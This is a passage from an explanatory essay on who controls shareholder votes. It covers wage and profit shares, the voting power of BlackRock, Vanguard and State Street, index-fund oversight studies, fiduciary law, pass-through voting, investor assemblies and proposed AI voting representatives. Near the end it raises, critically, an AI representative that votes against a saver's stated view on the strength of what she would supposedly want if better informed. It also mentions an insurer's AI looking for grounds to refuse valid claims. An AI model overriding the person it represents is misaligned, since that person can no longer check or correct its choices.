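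These figures are illustrative, and defenders of the ownership claim can fairly object that they leave out automation's benefits to customers. If automation made everything the household buys 20 percent cheaper, $48,000 in wages would buy as much as $60,000 did before, and the household would come out ahead. Competition might well lower some prices that much, but rents and other costs that depend on scarce land probably would not fall as far. Government could also tax the owner's gain and pay the households that lose. Voters would then be protecting those households, and each adult has one vote however little stock they own.

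Owners may also spend more when share prices rise, which creates work for other people. Generali Asset Management estimates, according to a 2026 Reuters column, that an 8 percent fall in American shares would lower economic output by nearly 0.4 percent. If rises affect output as much as falls do, a 10 percent gain would add about 0.5 percent, or roughly $1,200 per household, compared with the $12,000 lost in the example. Generali's strategists also expect the extra spending to come mainly from older, wealthier households, who spend much of their money on nonessentials, so companies that respond to this spending will mostly be serving those households.

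### How much households depend on pay

The household in the example earns far more from work than from shares, which is realistic for most American households. If it drew 4 percent of its $50,000 fund each year, it would get $2,000, a thirtieth of its wage. Workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of national income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn't—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, down from a peak of about 58 percent in 1970. Domestic corporate profits before tax reached a record 13.2 percent, up from an average of 9 percent in the year before the pandemic.

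The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a different measure, which covers businesses outside farming. On this measure, labour's share was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The Bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the previous quarter, which the Bureau must since have revised upwards. The share was between 60 and 66 percent for much of the period after the Second World War, according to Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues' figure of about 60 percent is therefore higher than either current measure.

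Shareholders do not receive everything that workers lose. In his Texas Border Business column, economic consultant M. Ray Perryman cites estimates that nearly 17 cents of each dollar of income covers wear on equipment and about another 10 cents goes to taxes. Faster spending on computers, which wear out quickly, raises the share that covers wear. Official statistics also somewhat overstate the shift from wages to profits, because partners in law firms and hedge funds often take their pay in a form that counts as profit.

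By a rough estimate, most families get far more income from pay than from corporate profits. Out of every $100 of national income, about $50 is pay and $13 is corporate profit. The bottom 90 percent of households by wealth own about 13 percent of household stock outside workplace plans, so even if American households received all the profit, these families would get about $1.70 of it. If they earned only half of all pay, which is probably an underestimate, they would still get about $25, nearly 15 times as much. Even if workplace accounts doubled their share of the profit, their pay would be more than seven times as large.

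On the same assumptions, if $100 moves from pay to profits, the bottom 90 percent lose $50 and get back about $13 through their shares. AI might spread the loss differently. Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist at the University of Minnesota, told the Hindustan Times that highly paid workers have typically done some of the tasks that AI can now perform. If those workers bear more of the loss, the bottom 90 percent would lose less than $50, but they would still be worse off unless their loss fell below about $13.

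## How asset managers vote savers' shares

A saver who stands to lose from a company's decision might hope her fund will vote against it, but employees of an asset manager cast the fund's votes. The manager has its own reasons to spend money on supervising companies or to save it. Those reasons largely determine whether intermediaries pass savers' interests on to boards, as the third premise assumes.

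The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described an earlier form of the problem in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). The owner of a small mill usually runs it, but the largest American companies of 1930 had so many shareholders that often none held enough votes to challenge the managers. Berle and Means judged that managers controlled 44 percent of the 200 largest non-financial companies, and that those held 58 percent of the group's combined wealth. This separation of ownership from control creates agency costs, the losses an owner bears because the person acting for them has different interests or knows more.

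Index funds add a second separation, between savers and the people who vote their shares. They also concentrate votes, so an asset manager with 40 million votes in the technician's health insurer can get a hearing that she never could with one share. But she cannot vote against the insurer's managers or sell her share in it, as a dissatisfied shareholder could in 1932. If she dislikes how the asset manager votes, her main option is to move her savings, provided her employer's plan offers an alternative.

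### How many votes the Big Three cast

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, known as the Big Three, together hold a little over a fifth of a typical large American company. Bebchuk and Hirst (2022), in *Big Three Power, and Why It Matters*, put their combined stake in the median company in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, at 21.9 percent at the end of 2021, up from 7.1 percent in 2000. Gormley and Kim (2026), in *Do Index Funds Monitor? Revisited*, give about 20 percent for most listed American companies. *Say on Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), a review of votes on executive pay, gives only 15 to 16 percent for the S&P 500. That would put the three firms back at their 2013 level, which is hard to reconcile with the growth of index funds since then.

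The Big Three's share of the votes cast is larger than their share of the stock because many other shareholders don't vote. The same review cites a study in which about 71 percent of retail shareholders and 9 percent of institutions did not vote. Suppose the Big Three hold 110 million of the insurer's 500 million shares, or 22 percent. If the other holders vote 73 percent of their 390 million shares, the Big Three cast 110 million of about 395 million votes, or about 28 percent.

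Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) estimated in *The Specter of the Giant Three* that, if past growth continued, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street could cast as much as 40 percent of the votes in S&P 500 companies within two decades.

| Year | Big Three share of S&P 500 stock | Share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 10.8% | 12.5% |
| 2017 | 19.5% | 25.4% |
| 2021 | 21.9% | 27.5% |
| 2028 (projected) | 27.6% | 34.3% |
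| 2038 (projected) | 33.4% | 40.8% |

The projections use averages and the earlier figures use medians, so the two parts of the table aren't exactly comparable. Even so, growth seems slower than projected. If the Big Three still hold about 22 percent, they would need to gain more than five points by 2028 to match the projection, but they gained about 0.7 points a year between 2000 and 2021. Barbara Novick, then BlackRock's vice chairman, had warned that such extrapolation ignores changes in which products and managers investors favour. Bebchuk and Hirst accept that the growth rate is uncertain, but they expect the three firms to stay dominant because large index funds are cheaper to run, easier to trade and can quickly copy a rival's new product.

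Novick and her colleague Matthew Mallow also argued that the three firms do not coordinate their votes and that close votes are rare. Bebchuk and Hirst reply that the firms' votes are correlated, and that directors want large majorities as well as wins. If 95 percent of other votes support a director and the three firms vote against her, she keeps her seat with about 69 percent support, but other boards will notice the drop.

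In a 2018 paper, Harvard law professor John Coates called the resulting concentration the "problem of twelve" and predicted that about twelve people would soon have practical power over most listed American companies. The index fund business favours a few very large providers, and at each one a few executives approve the policies its staff follow when voting at thousands of meetings. Coates worries that these people will use their power too much, while Bebchuk and Hirst think they use it too little.

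### What an asset manager earns from oversight

Suppose better oversight would add $1 billion to the insurer's value. If an asset manager's funds hold 8 percent of the shares, its clients would gain $80 million. A manager that charges 0.05 percent of assets a year would collect an extra $40,000 a year in fees, or $800,000 over twenty years, which is 1 percent of the clients' gain. The clients would benefit even if the oversight cost $10 million, but a manager that considered only its fees would not spend $1 million on it.

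The asset manager also can't easily use the improvement to attract customers. A rival whose funds hold 10 percent of the insurer gains $100 million for its own clients without spending anything. Two funds that track the same index earn the same return before fees, so they compete mostly on price. At a fee of 0.05 percent, the technician pays $50 a year on her $100,000. She keeps nearly all the money, but the fee leaves little to pay for supervising the companies she owns.

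Vanguard's funds own Vanguard, so it has no outside shareholders who want higher profits, but it too attracts savers by keeping costs down. Stewardship is what a fund does as an owner, chiefly voting and talking to company management. *Do Index Funds Monitor?* (Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues, 2021) cites a count by Bebchuk and Hirst in which an average of 21 stewardship staff at each of the three firms covered 17,849 companies. That is about 850 companies per person, or roughly two working hours a year on each company.

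Bebchuk and Hirst also see reasons for asset managers to be too deferential to companies. Asset managers sell services such as retirement plans to the companies whose shares they vote, and a company may be unwilling to hire a critic. An investor that tries to influence who controls a company takes on extra legal duties, and asset managers that use their power openly risk a political backlash.

Defenders reply that these sums leave out much of the benefit. The law professors Jill Fisch, Assaf Hamdani and Steven Davidoff Solomon argue that index funds compete for savings with funds that pick shares, so their managers want companies to be well run. Large public pension funds may also care how an asset manager votes when they decide whether to hire it. If an index fund can't sell a badly run company, its manager has more reason to press for changes. Jack Bogle, the founder of Vanguard, considered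 index funds the best hope for corporate governance, according to Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management*.

Size also helps, because an asset manager can apply one rule to every company it holds. Suppose a policy of opposing a device that protects weak executives adds $10 million to the value of each of 3,000 companies, or $30 billion in total. If a manager's clients own 8 percent of the shares, they gain $2.4 billion, and the manager earns an extra $1.2 million a year in fees. That could easily pay for writing and applying the policy. Fees would not cover the cost of finding out how one insurer's claims system treats patients, because that takes detailed work on a single company and might not raise its value at all. Managers therefore have more incentive to set general rules about how boards work than to look closely at what companies do.

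### Do index funds supervise less?

Heath and colleagues (*Review of Financial Studies*, 2022) compared how index funds and active funds, which pick their own shares, voted at the same companies in the same years. They focused on proposals where management disagreed with Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a firm that advises investors on how to vote. On these, index funds were 10.1 percentage points more likely than active funds to side with management, and 11.3 points more likely on executive pay. Index funds with low fees sided with management more often than those with high fees.

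Asset managers often say they settle problems in private meetings and then support the proposals they have negotiated, which could explain their votes for management's proposals. But Heath and colleagues found that index funds also sided with management more often on proposals from other shareholders, which private negotiation explains less well.

Heath and colleagues then tried to measure the effect of index funds on companies. Every year the index provider Russell ranks American companies by size, placing roughly the largest thousand in one index and the next two thousand in another. A company that slips out of the first becomes one of the biggest members of the second, so index funds buy more of its shares. They found that index funds' stakes in such companies rose by about 1.3 percentage points and active funds' stakes fell by about 2.2. Executives' pay became about a third less sensitive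 to the share price, boards became less independent, and the companies' value and profitability fell.

Gormley and Kim argue that this second part rests on a faulty comparison. Suppose company A shrinks and drops into the smaller-company index. It should be compared with company B, which also shrank but just avoided dropping. Heath and colleagues' statistical model also compared A with companies like C, which had been growing and had nearly risen into the larger-company index. If C's profits were already improving, A would look worse by comparison even if index funds had no effect on it.

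Gormley and Kim reran the analysis on the original data, comparing only companies that had started in the same index. Index funds' stakes still rose by about 1.2 points, but the harmful effects on pay, value and profitability were gone. Boards still became less independent at companies moving into the smaller-company index, but they did not become more independent at companies moving the other way. The effect disappeared when Gormley and Kim combined the two groups. The fall in active funds' stakes was no longer statistically significant. Index funds mainly replaced institutions with very small stakes, so the number of institutions holding a typical company fell by 8 to 14, from an average of 195.

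The correction is convincing because it uses the original data and code and the flaw is easy to see. Gormley helped write earlier studies that Heath and colleagues had contradicted, but he and Kim also report that one finding from those studies, that index funds make boards more independent, disappears when they track the same companies over time.

The correction supports only a limited conclusion. If index funds replaced investors who held tiny stakes and paid little attention, supervising companies at least as closely as those investors did is a low standard. Gormley and Kim say that the Russell comparison cannot show what happens when index funds replace active ones. It also measures a small change, about 1.2 percentage points of ownership, whereas the Big Three's stake in large companies rose by almost 15 points between 2000 and 2021. In a summary for the European Corporate Governance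 Institute (ECGI), they write that index funds may even be helping, but their paper supports only the weaker claim that there is no evidence of harm.

Their correction does not change the 10-point gap in voting, but they interpret it differently. Other research finds that investors who study a proposal before voting are more likely to depart from ISS's advice, so a fund that sides with management against ISS may have studied the proposal. The vote alone does not show whether a fund did so or deferred to executives. Heath and colleagues' finding on fees suggests deference, because the funds with the least money for research sided with management most.

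### Advisers, regulators and politics

Few investors can study every proposal at every company they own, so many buy advice. ISS and Glass Lewis together had about 90 percent of this market in 2021. These proxy advisers publish a recommendation on each vote, and some cast clients' votes under standing instructions. Mallow estimated that their recommendations determine 20 to 30 percent of the votes of institutions without stewardship teams. Bebchuk and Hirst accept that ISS has influence but calculate that it sways fewer votes than the Big Three hold.

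The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has recently made it riskier for large investors to press companies. An investor with more than 5 percent of a company's shares must report the stake to the SEC. Investors that don't seek to influence control of the company can usually file a short form, Schedule 13G, while others must file the longer Schedule 13D and update it much more often. Heath and colleagues found no index fund that had filed a 13D. In February 2025, SEC staff said that an investor may lose the right to use the short form if it pressures management, for example by making its votes for directors conditional on a climate policy or a change in executive pay. Investors may still explain their views and how those views affect their votes.

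BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they studied the guidance. Investors who file the short form can still influence companies by talking and voting, as Gormley and Kim argue, but they have less influence if they are not allowed to say "change this or we will vote against you." The SEC also made it easier that month for companies to leave shareholder proposals off the ballot, and in November 2025 its staff stopped ruling on most disputes about these proposals for the coming season.

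Average support for environmental and social proposals fell from 18.8 percent of votes in 2023 to 11.6 percent in 2025, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026). Support for corporate governance proposals stayed at about 30 percent, so investors had not turned against shareholder proposals in general. Political pressure probably explains part of the fall, but investors may also have thought the newer proposals were too detailed or had little to do with a company's value. Vote totals don't show how much each factor contributed.

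BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have also changed their written policies. Weil's *The Big Three & ESG* (environmental, social and governance matters), a law firm's guide to the 2026 voting season, reports that all three have dropped references to board diversity and that State Street now expects less sustainability reporting. The three firms gave little support to challengers for board seats in 2025. Goswami (2025), in *Activist investors are losing the Big Three*, reports that Vanguard voted for 8.6 percent of them, State Street for 11 percent and BlackRock for 14 percent.

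Conservative critics still say the firms interfere too much. Padfield (2026), in *After Years of Weaponizing Shareholder Voting, Will the Big Three Escape Accountability?*, argues that funds sold as passive may break consumer protection law if they don't properly disclose how actively they vote. Lucas (2026), in *'ESG Hasn't Gone Away'*, reports that the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, urged President Trump and the SEC in June 2026 to impose lasting limits on the three firms' voting power. Both articles appeared in the Daily Signal, a conservative outlet.

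Proxy advisers have faced the same pressure. By November 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, was investigating ISS and Glass Lewis, and in December Trump ordered a review of the rules that govern them. In January 2026 the asset management arm of JPMorgan, the largest American bank, said it would stop using proxy advisers and rely on AI tools instead. If other asset managers follow, AI systems will help decide how savers' shares are voted, as well as do the work that companies give them.

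### Whether the power is legitimate

Bebchuk and Hirst want asset managers to use their votes more. *ESG and Asset Manager Capitalism*, a paper in political philosophy, argues that managers have no right to use those votes to make public policy. In 2021 a small hedge fund called Engine No. 1, which wanted to prepare ExxonMobil for a shift away from oil, won three seats on the company's board with the support of the Big Three. On the same day, a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions. The paper treats the two events as alike because each imposed rules on an oil company for public reasons. However, citizens can change the law a court applies through elections, but they do not elect asset managers' staff.

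The Exxon example may overstate what the vote achieved. In October 2023, Exxon agreed to buy the shale oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion, so the new directors had not turned the company away from oil. But the argument does not depend on Exxon. If a few firms can set terms for almost every listed company, their power resembles a regulator's, whether or not they use it well.

Matt Levine, a columnist at Bloomberg, observes that the large asset managers are representative in a loose sense, because millions of people choose to give them money and trust them to make decisions. Savers who object can leave, and several Republican-led states withdrew money from BlackRock in 2022 and 2023 over its policies on fossil fuels. Some asset managers have also begun to let savers cast the votes themselves.

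The paper argues that most savers pay no attention to corporate votes and have little choice of manager because a few firms dominate the industry. It adds that the problem would remain even if every saver paid attention, since votes are allocated by the dollar and people without savings have none. If American households voted the stock they hold outside workplace plans, the wealthiest tenth would have nearly seven times as many votes as everyone else combined. Control would therefore rest with either unelected experts or the rich.

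This objection is strong when votes concern matters that affect everyone, such as emissions, and much weaker when they concern a company's accounts or its directors' competence. Shareholders have always decided those questions in proportion to their stakes, and outsiders have little claim to a say in them. Many decisions fall in between, such as whether an insurer should pay valid claims quickly, which is a commercial choice for its owners but matters a great deal to patients who own no shares. The paper accepts that regulation by asset managers can be better than none when legislatures fail to act. It would also let public pension funds and the sovereign wealth funds of democracies cast their own votes, because elected governments oversee them.

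Governments also limit what asset managers can do, and events of the last two years weaken the paper's claim that no institution checks them. Officials made threats and rewrote rules, and the firms changed their policies. But this pressure came from government rather than savers, most of whom gave no instructions when the firms took up environmental and social causes or when they later retreated from them.

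## Whether savers can tell their funds what to do

A saver who wants a say in how companies behave may have no way to get one, because the people who vote her fund's shares don't have to ask what she wants or act on her answer. Even if she can give instructions, she may sensibly not bother, because one small holding won't change the result. This second problem, rational indifference, needs a different remedy.

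Suppose a proposal at the technician's health insurer would raise its value by 1 percent. Her one $100 share would gain $1, so spending an hour reading the proposal would not be worth her time even if her vote alone decided the matter. She would have a better reason to read a proposal that made the insurer pay valid claims like her $400 one. But the insurer has 500 million shares, so her vote would almost certainly make no difference. A new channel does not change these numbers, and easier voting does not help savers who have no vote.

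### Choosing a fund, leaving it and electing trustees

Suppose the technician's employer enrolled her automatically. The employer, or a committee it appointed, chose the plan's provider and the funds on offer. Because she made no choice, her money went into the default, which in American plans is usually a target-date fund, a mix of shares and bonds that becomes safer as retirement approaches. Vanguard (2026) reports in *How America Saves*, which covers nearly five million American workers, that workplace saving once relied on individual action and now depends mainly on how employers design their plans. This change has helped many people save, but it also means many savers never made a choice that a fund could treat as an instruction.

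She can switch to another fund if the plan offers one. But if she moves from one manager's S&P 500 fund to another's, the new fund will also hold the insurer. The old manager loses about $50 a year in fees and can't tell whether she left because of its votes, its fees or its website. If she moved to a fund that excludes the insurer, she would no longer own it, but other investors would then hold her shares and vote them.

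Leaving the plan would usually cost her the employer's contributions. American plans also restrict withdrawals by current employees, and the government normally charges an extra 10 percent tax on money taken out early.

Large asset owners can have more effect than individual savers when they leave an asset manager, because the manager notices the loss. The Dutch pension fund PFZW, which covers health and welfare workers, withdrew €14.5 billion from BlackRock in September 2025 over sustainability, according to *Say-on-Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers*. But the fund made that decision, and the members whose savings it moved may have agreed, disagreed or never heard about it.

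Some pension schemes let members choose trustees. Members of CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, elect six of its 13 board members. British law requires most traditional workplace schemes to let members nominate at least a third of the trustees. Representatives of workers and pensioners sit alongside those of employers on the boards of Dutch industry funds. Trustees can influence what a fund does, and because each has a large say, they have reason to study the questions it faces.

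Savers' influence over their funds is weakest where automatic enrolment is most common. Workers in a typical American 401(k) do not elect anyone to run the plan. Nest, which the British government set up to support automatic enrolment, consults a panel of members, but members do not elect its trustee. Workers who bear the investment risk themselves therefore often have less say than workers who are promised a set pension.

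### How the law defines savers' interest

Even trustees chosen by workers cannot simply do what workers want. In the 1984 English case *Cowan v Scargill*, the miners' union had appointed half the trustees of the coal miners' pension scheme. Those trustees refused to approve an investment plan unless it ended new overseas investment and avoided industries that competed with coal. The judge ruled against them, holding that trustees must set aside their own views and normally pursue the members' best financial interests. Many members had already retired, and keeping mines open would not have made their pensions any safer.

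American law is stricter. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs most private employers' plans, requires those who run a plan to act solely in members' interests and for the "exclusive purpose" of providing benefits and paying reasonable expenses. In 2014 the Supreme Court interpreted "benefits" to mean financial benefits such as retirement income. Even if every member of the technician's plan would accept slightly lower returns in exchange for fairer treatment of patients, a committee that acted on their wishes would risk breaking the law.

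Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries In Proxy Voting*, traces the use of this principle in voting to 1988. That year the Labor Department, which enforces ERISA, wrote in its "Avon Letter" that managing a plan's shares includes voting them, for the exclusive benefit of members. Daly, who directs the SEC's investment management division, finds the principle uncontroversial but objects that it grew into a habit of voting on everything, which made managers dependent on proxy advisers.

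The Labor Department's rules have changed with each recent administration. A 2020 rule required plans to choose investments on financial grounds alone. A 2022 rule let plans consider climate change and similar matters when these affected risk and return, and let employers consider members' preferences when drawing up a list of sound funds. Congress voted to overturn the 2022 rule, but President Biden vetoed the attempt, and in May 2025 the department told a court that it would replace the rule. President Trump's December 2025 order on proxy advisers also told the department to revise its guidance on voting. These disputes have been about which facts are relevant to returns, and neither rule let a plan give up retirement income for another purpose.

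In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas found that American Airlines had breached its duty of loyalty by failing to keep BlackRock's environmental and social aims, including in its voting, out of the management of the airline's retirement plan. He later found that workers had not lost money and awarded no damages, but the ruling still gives employers reason to be careful, and they have little to gain from asking workers what they want beyond money.

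Trustees in Britain have more room to act on savers' views. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, concluded in 2014 that trustees may act on a non-financial concern if they have good reason to think members share it and the decision does not risk significant financial harm. It thought that trustees probably could not act if members were evenly divided, but might be able to if a majority opposed an investment and the rest were neutral. The test allows trustees to act on members' views but does not require them to.

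There is a serious case for the financial definition, because members who disagree about politics nearly all want larger pensions, and a court can check whether a trustee pursued returns much more easily than whether he served their values. But the duty covers only the value of a saver's shares, not her pay, the prices she pays or any harm companies do to her directly. BlackRock's *Investment Stewardship Voting Spotlight* describes the policies it applies for more than three quarters of its clients' public equity assets as focused solely on those clients' long-term financial interests.

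### How pass-through voting works

Pass-through voting lets a fund's investors decide how their portion of its shares is voted. A saver in an eligible fund logs in to her account and picks a voting policy, which she can change at any time. Before a company's meeting, the manager works out what fraction of the fund belongs to savers who chose each policy and divides the fund's votes accordingly. If the fund can vote 10 million of the insurer's shares, and savers who own 3 percent of the fund picked the same policy, 300,000 shares follow that policy, whatever the manager does with the rest. According to Vanguard's *Investor Choice*, the calculation leaves out shares the fund has lent to other investors, and the fund's own policy applies to anyone who doesn't pick one.

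The Big Three all offer some version of this.

| Manager | Eligible money | Take-up |
|---|---|---|
| BlackRock, June 2026 | $3.96 trillion | $923 billion, or 23% |
| Vanguard, 2026 | about $4 trillion | $151 billion, or 4%; 507,000 of roughly 22 million investors |
| State Street, March 2025 | $1.9 trillion | about 12% of eligible institutional money; over 25,000 US fund investors |

BlackRock's figure is the highest, probably because its programme began with institutions, which have staff to think about voting. It opened the programme to individuals in February 2024, offering the choice to more than three million accounts in one S&P 500 fund. At that time, clients with $598 billion of an eligible $2.6 trillion, also 23 percent, were taking part. Eligible money has since grown by half, but the proportion using the choice has not risen. The figures from State Street Global Advisors (2025)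 are older, and the firm also counted 146,000 investors who had joined a trial for some of its Irish funds. By September 2025 its programme covered over 80 percent of eligible index equity assets, according to State Street Investment Management's *Stewardship report 2025*.

Vanguard's programme grew fastest (Vanguard, 2026). In a year, its participants rose from 82,000 to 507,000 and their assets from $9 billion to $151 billion. The average holding rose from about $110,000 to about $300,000, so some of the newcomers must have had large holdings. Nearly 80 employers now choose a voting policy for retirement plans that together have more than a million members. The technician's savings could therefore be in a voting choice programme without her choosing anything, because her employer would have chosen the policy.

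Vanguard's menu has five policies. Percentages are by assets, so a saver with $1 million counts ten times as much as one with $100,000.

| Policy | How the shares are voted | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company Board-Aligned | As the company's board recommends | 24% | 38% |
| Fund Proxy Policy | Under the fund trustees' own policy, which seeks long-term returns | 35% | 28% |
| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | Against environmental and social proposals unless they directly add revenue | 23% | 22% |
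| Glass Lewis ESG | As the adviser Glass Lewis recommends, with more weight on environmental and social disclosure | 18% | 12% |
| Mirror Voting | In roughly the same proportions as other shareholders | 1% | 1% |

A vote under the ESG policy can differ sharply from the default. Vanguard supported none of the 241 environmental and social shareholder proposals it considered at American companies, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Vanguard releases investment stewardship report* (2026). But savers' choices affect few votes. Suppose Vanguard is the manager that votes 40 million of the insurer's 500 million shares, all through eligible funds. At the 2026 rates, about 1.5 million of these shares would follow an active choice, including about 180,000 that would follow the ESG policy, which is less than 0.04 percent of the company. If every saver took part and chose in the same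 proportions, the ESG policy would direct about 1 percent of the company's shares.

### Choosing a policy and deciding a question

In the 2025 season, the voting policies that Vanguard's savers chose applied to nearly 14,000 ballot items at 1,300 meetings, according to Vanguard (2025). Savers have little reason to study each proposal, so letting them choose one policy for thousands of votes is sensible. A saver who would never spend an hour on one proposal might spend five minutes choosing a policy for all of them, but she then has to accept every vote cast under it.

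Bundling can even produce votes that go against what savers want. Suppose five savers with equal holdings face three shareholder proposals at the insurer. The board opposes all three and the ESG policy supports all three. Each saver picks the policy that matches her views on most of the proposals.

| Saver | Executive pay | Emissions | Claims handling | Policy she picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | For | Against | Against | Board-aligned |
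| B | Against | For | Against | Board-aligned |
| C | Against | Against | For | Board-aligned |
| D | For | For | For | ESG |
| E | For | For | For | ESG |

Three of the five savers support each proposal, but three of the five choose the board-aligned policy, so 60 percent of their shares are voted against every proposal. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox. Real savers may not be divided so neatly, but figures on which policies they choose cannot show what most of them think about any single question.

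Large clients can have a say in how their shares are voted. BlackRock lets institutions in some pooled funds write their own voting policy, and clients with separately managed accounts can decide individual votes at the companies they care about most. State Street offers a sustainability service whose voting policy reflects the views of the clients who join it.

Even a saver who decided every ballot item would have no say over most of what companies do. Boards and qualifying shareholders decide what goes on the ballot, and a person who owns shares only through a fund cannot submit a proposal. Managers typically decide without a shareholder vote whether an insurer's AI system should look for grounds to refuse claims.

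### What savers want when asked

In Vanguard's research, 83 percent of investors said that asset managers should consider their preferences in voting, and 57 percent said they wanted to take part in a voting programme. About 2 percent of eligible investors take part. Some of the others may never have heard of the programme, and saying yes in a survey takes little effort. Convenience also seems to matter, since in Vanguard's 2025 data, clients who held funds directly with the firm were about twice as likely to take part as eligible investors overall.

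Savers who do choose a policy differ widely in their choices. Among Vanguard's direct clients in 2025, participants with less than $100,000 to invest chose the ESG policy for 40 percent of their money, while those with $5 million or more chose it for 13 percent. Women chose it more often than men, and younger clients much more often than older ones. Its overall share was 18 percent because wealthy savers hold most of the money. Counting each saver equally would show more support for the ESG policy than counting dollars, which matters for any claim about what savers want.

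The best evidence that savers will give up money for other aims comes from a Dutch pension fund for shop workers. *Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments* (2021), by Rob Bauer, Tobias Ruof and Paul Smeets, describes the experiment. The fund let members vote on whether it should press companies harder on selected United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, a list of social and environmental targets. Members knew that the result would affect the fund's policy. About two thirds of those who took part voted in favour, including many who expected returns to suffer. The researchers found that concern for others explained much of the support, which remained strong in a second survey after the fund had acted on the vote.

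Only a small fraction of the fund's members took part, and they may have cared more about the subject than those who didn't. Members also risked little, because the fund then aimed to pay a set pension and one member's vote hardly affected the outcome. A saver whose own account would bear the whole loss might vote differently. Still, the vote is hard to reconcile with the legal assumption that members' interest in a pension fund is purely financial.

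Other research suggests that savers care more about money. Stefano Giglio and colleagues surveyed Vanguard clients in 2021 and 2022, and 45 percent saw no reason to hold ESG investments, while 25 percent gave ethics as their main reason. Florian Heeb and colleagues found in *Do Investors Care about Impact?* (2023) that investors would pay extra for a sustainable fund but not significantly more for one that saved far more emissions. These investors seem to have been paying for a good feeling, whereas shareholders in Hart and Zingales's model weigh how much harm is done.

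The ESG policy's share at Vanguard fell from 45 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2026, but the programme also changed in that time, so the figures do not show how many savers changed their minds. The 2023 programme covered only three funds, one of them an ESG fund whose holders naturally favoured that policy. Vanguard later added many ordinary funds, new policies and employers.

### Assemblies of randomly chosen investors

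Luigi Zingales, Oliver Hart and the political theorist Hélène Landemore have proposed investor assemblies. Under the plan described in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025), a fund would draw about 150 of its investors at random to hear experts, discuss the moral trade-offs in companies' decisions and draft guidelines for the fund's managers to follow. The plan is modelled on citizens' assemblies, which governments have used on divisive questions. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended legalising abortion, and about two thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year.

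An assembly deals directly with rational indifference, because a saver who is one of 150 has a real chance of influencing the result and the fund can pay for her time. If 60 percent of a fund's savers hold a view, a random group of 150 will contain a majority for it about 99 times in 100. The fund could also give every saver the same chance of selection, whatever her balance.

But people drawn at random can decline. If only one in twenty accepts, the assembly may consist of people with spare time and strong opinions. Fulay and colleagues also mention the cost and the risk that powerful companies will try to influence the members. Millions of other savers would still have no part in the decisions, as they have none now. An assembly would overcome its members' indifference, but the hardest step comes afterwards. The guidelines have force only if the manager adopts them, and in an ERISA plan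 the employer would have to justify any loss they caused.

### AI representatives that vote for savers

Fulay and colleagues propose giving each saver an AI representative, a large language model that estimates the probability that she would support each proposal put to a vote. The saver would first answer multiple-choice and open questions about her background and her views on likely topics such as climate policy. One version gives the model these answers each time it considers a proposal. Another trains the model further on people's past choices, which may make it more accurate on familiar subjects and less reliable on new ones. The saver would receive an explanation of each vote and could correct it.

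The fund combines the estimates by weighting each saver by her money:

support = Σ vᵢpᵢ

Here vᵢ is saver i's fraction of the fund and pᵢ is the model's estimated probability that she would vote yes. The fund could split its votes in this proportion or cast them all with the majority.

Fulay and colleagues also leave open whether to round each probability to a yes or a no before adding up the votes, and the choice can change the result. Suppose three savers own 10, 30 and 60 percent of a fund, and the model gives them probabilities of 90, 90 and 40 percent of voting yes. Without rounding, support is 0.09 + 0.27 + 0.24, or 60 percent, and a fund that follows the majority votes yes. With rounding, the largest saver counts as a no, support falls to 40 percent, and the fund votes no. Not rounding keeps more information but encourages savers to exaggerate, because one who leans slightly towards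 yes gains influence by claiming to be certain. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models how people strategically choose what to reveal to an AI system that represents them.

Nobody has yet shown that the scheme works for shareholders. Fulay and colleagues ran no experiment, but they suggest collecting savers' actual votes on past proposals, comparing them with the model's predictions, and then running trials with asset managers. Their confidence comes from research on other subjects. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and built an AI agent from each interview. The agents matched people's answers to a long-running social survey about 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Votes on shareholder proposals are harder to predict, because most savers have never thought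 about questions such as the voting rights of a company's different shares and may have no settled opinion.

Fulay and colleagues suggest that an AI model might eventually estimate how a saver would vote if she had the time and knowledge to study the question, an idea they take from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. That could produce better votes. But if the model votes against her stated view because it estimates that she would have changed her mind if she were better informed, she can't easily tell whether it is right.

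They also acknowledge that models may predict majority groups better than minorities, that many representatives built on similar models could make the same mistake together, and that it is unclear who is responsible for a wrong vote. They cite Kulveit and colleagues' warning that people may lose influence by leaving decisions to AI, and reply that small investors have so little influence now that a representative could increase it. This reply is fair if the alternative is an asset manager who never consults savers, but weaker if the alternative is an assembly, where people do the thinking themselves.

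An AI representative makes voting easier, but it does not give one saver's vote any more effect, so she has little more reason to teach it than to read proposals. Fulay and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time savers spend teaching the model and how accurately it represents them. A worker who never picked a fund is unlikely to sit through a two-hour interview about corporate governance. The fund could guess her views from her age and income instead, but it would then be voting on a prediction about people like her, without any instruction from her. The fund must also agree to follow the representative's votes, and in the technician's plan the employer would still have to decide whether ERISA allows votes that put something else ahead of returns.

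## What owners of the whole market want from companies

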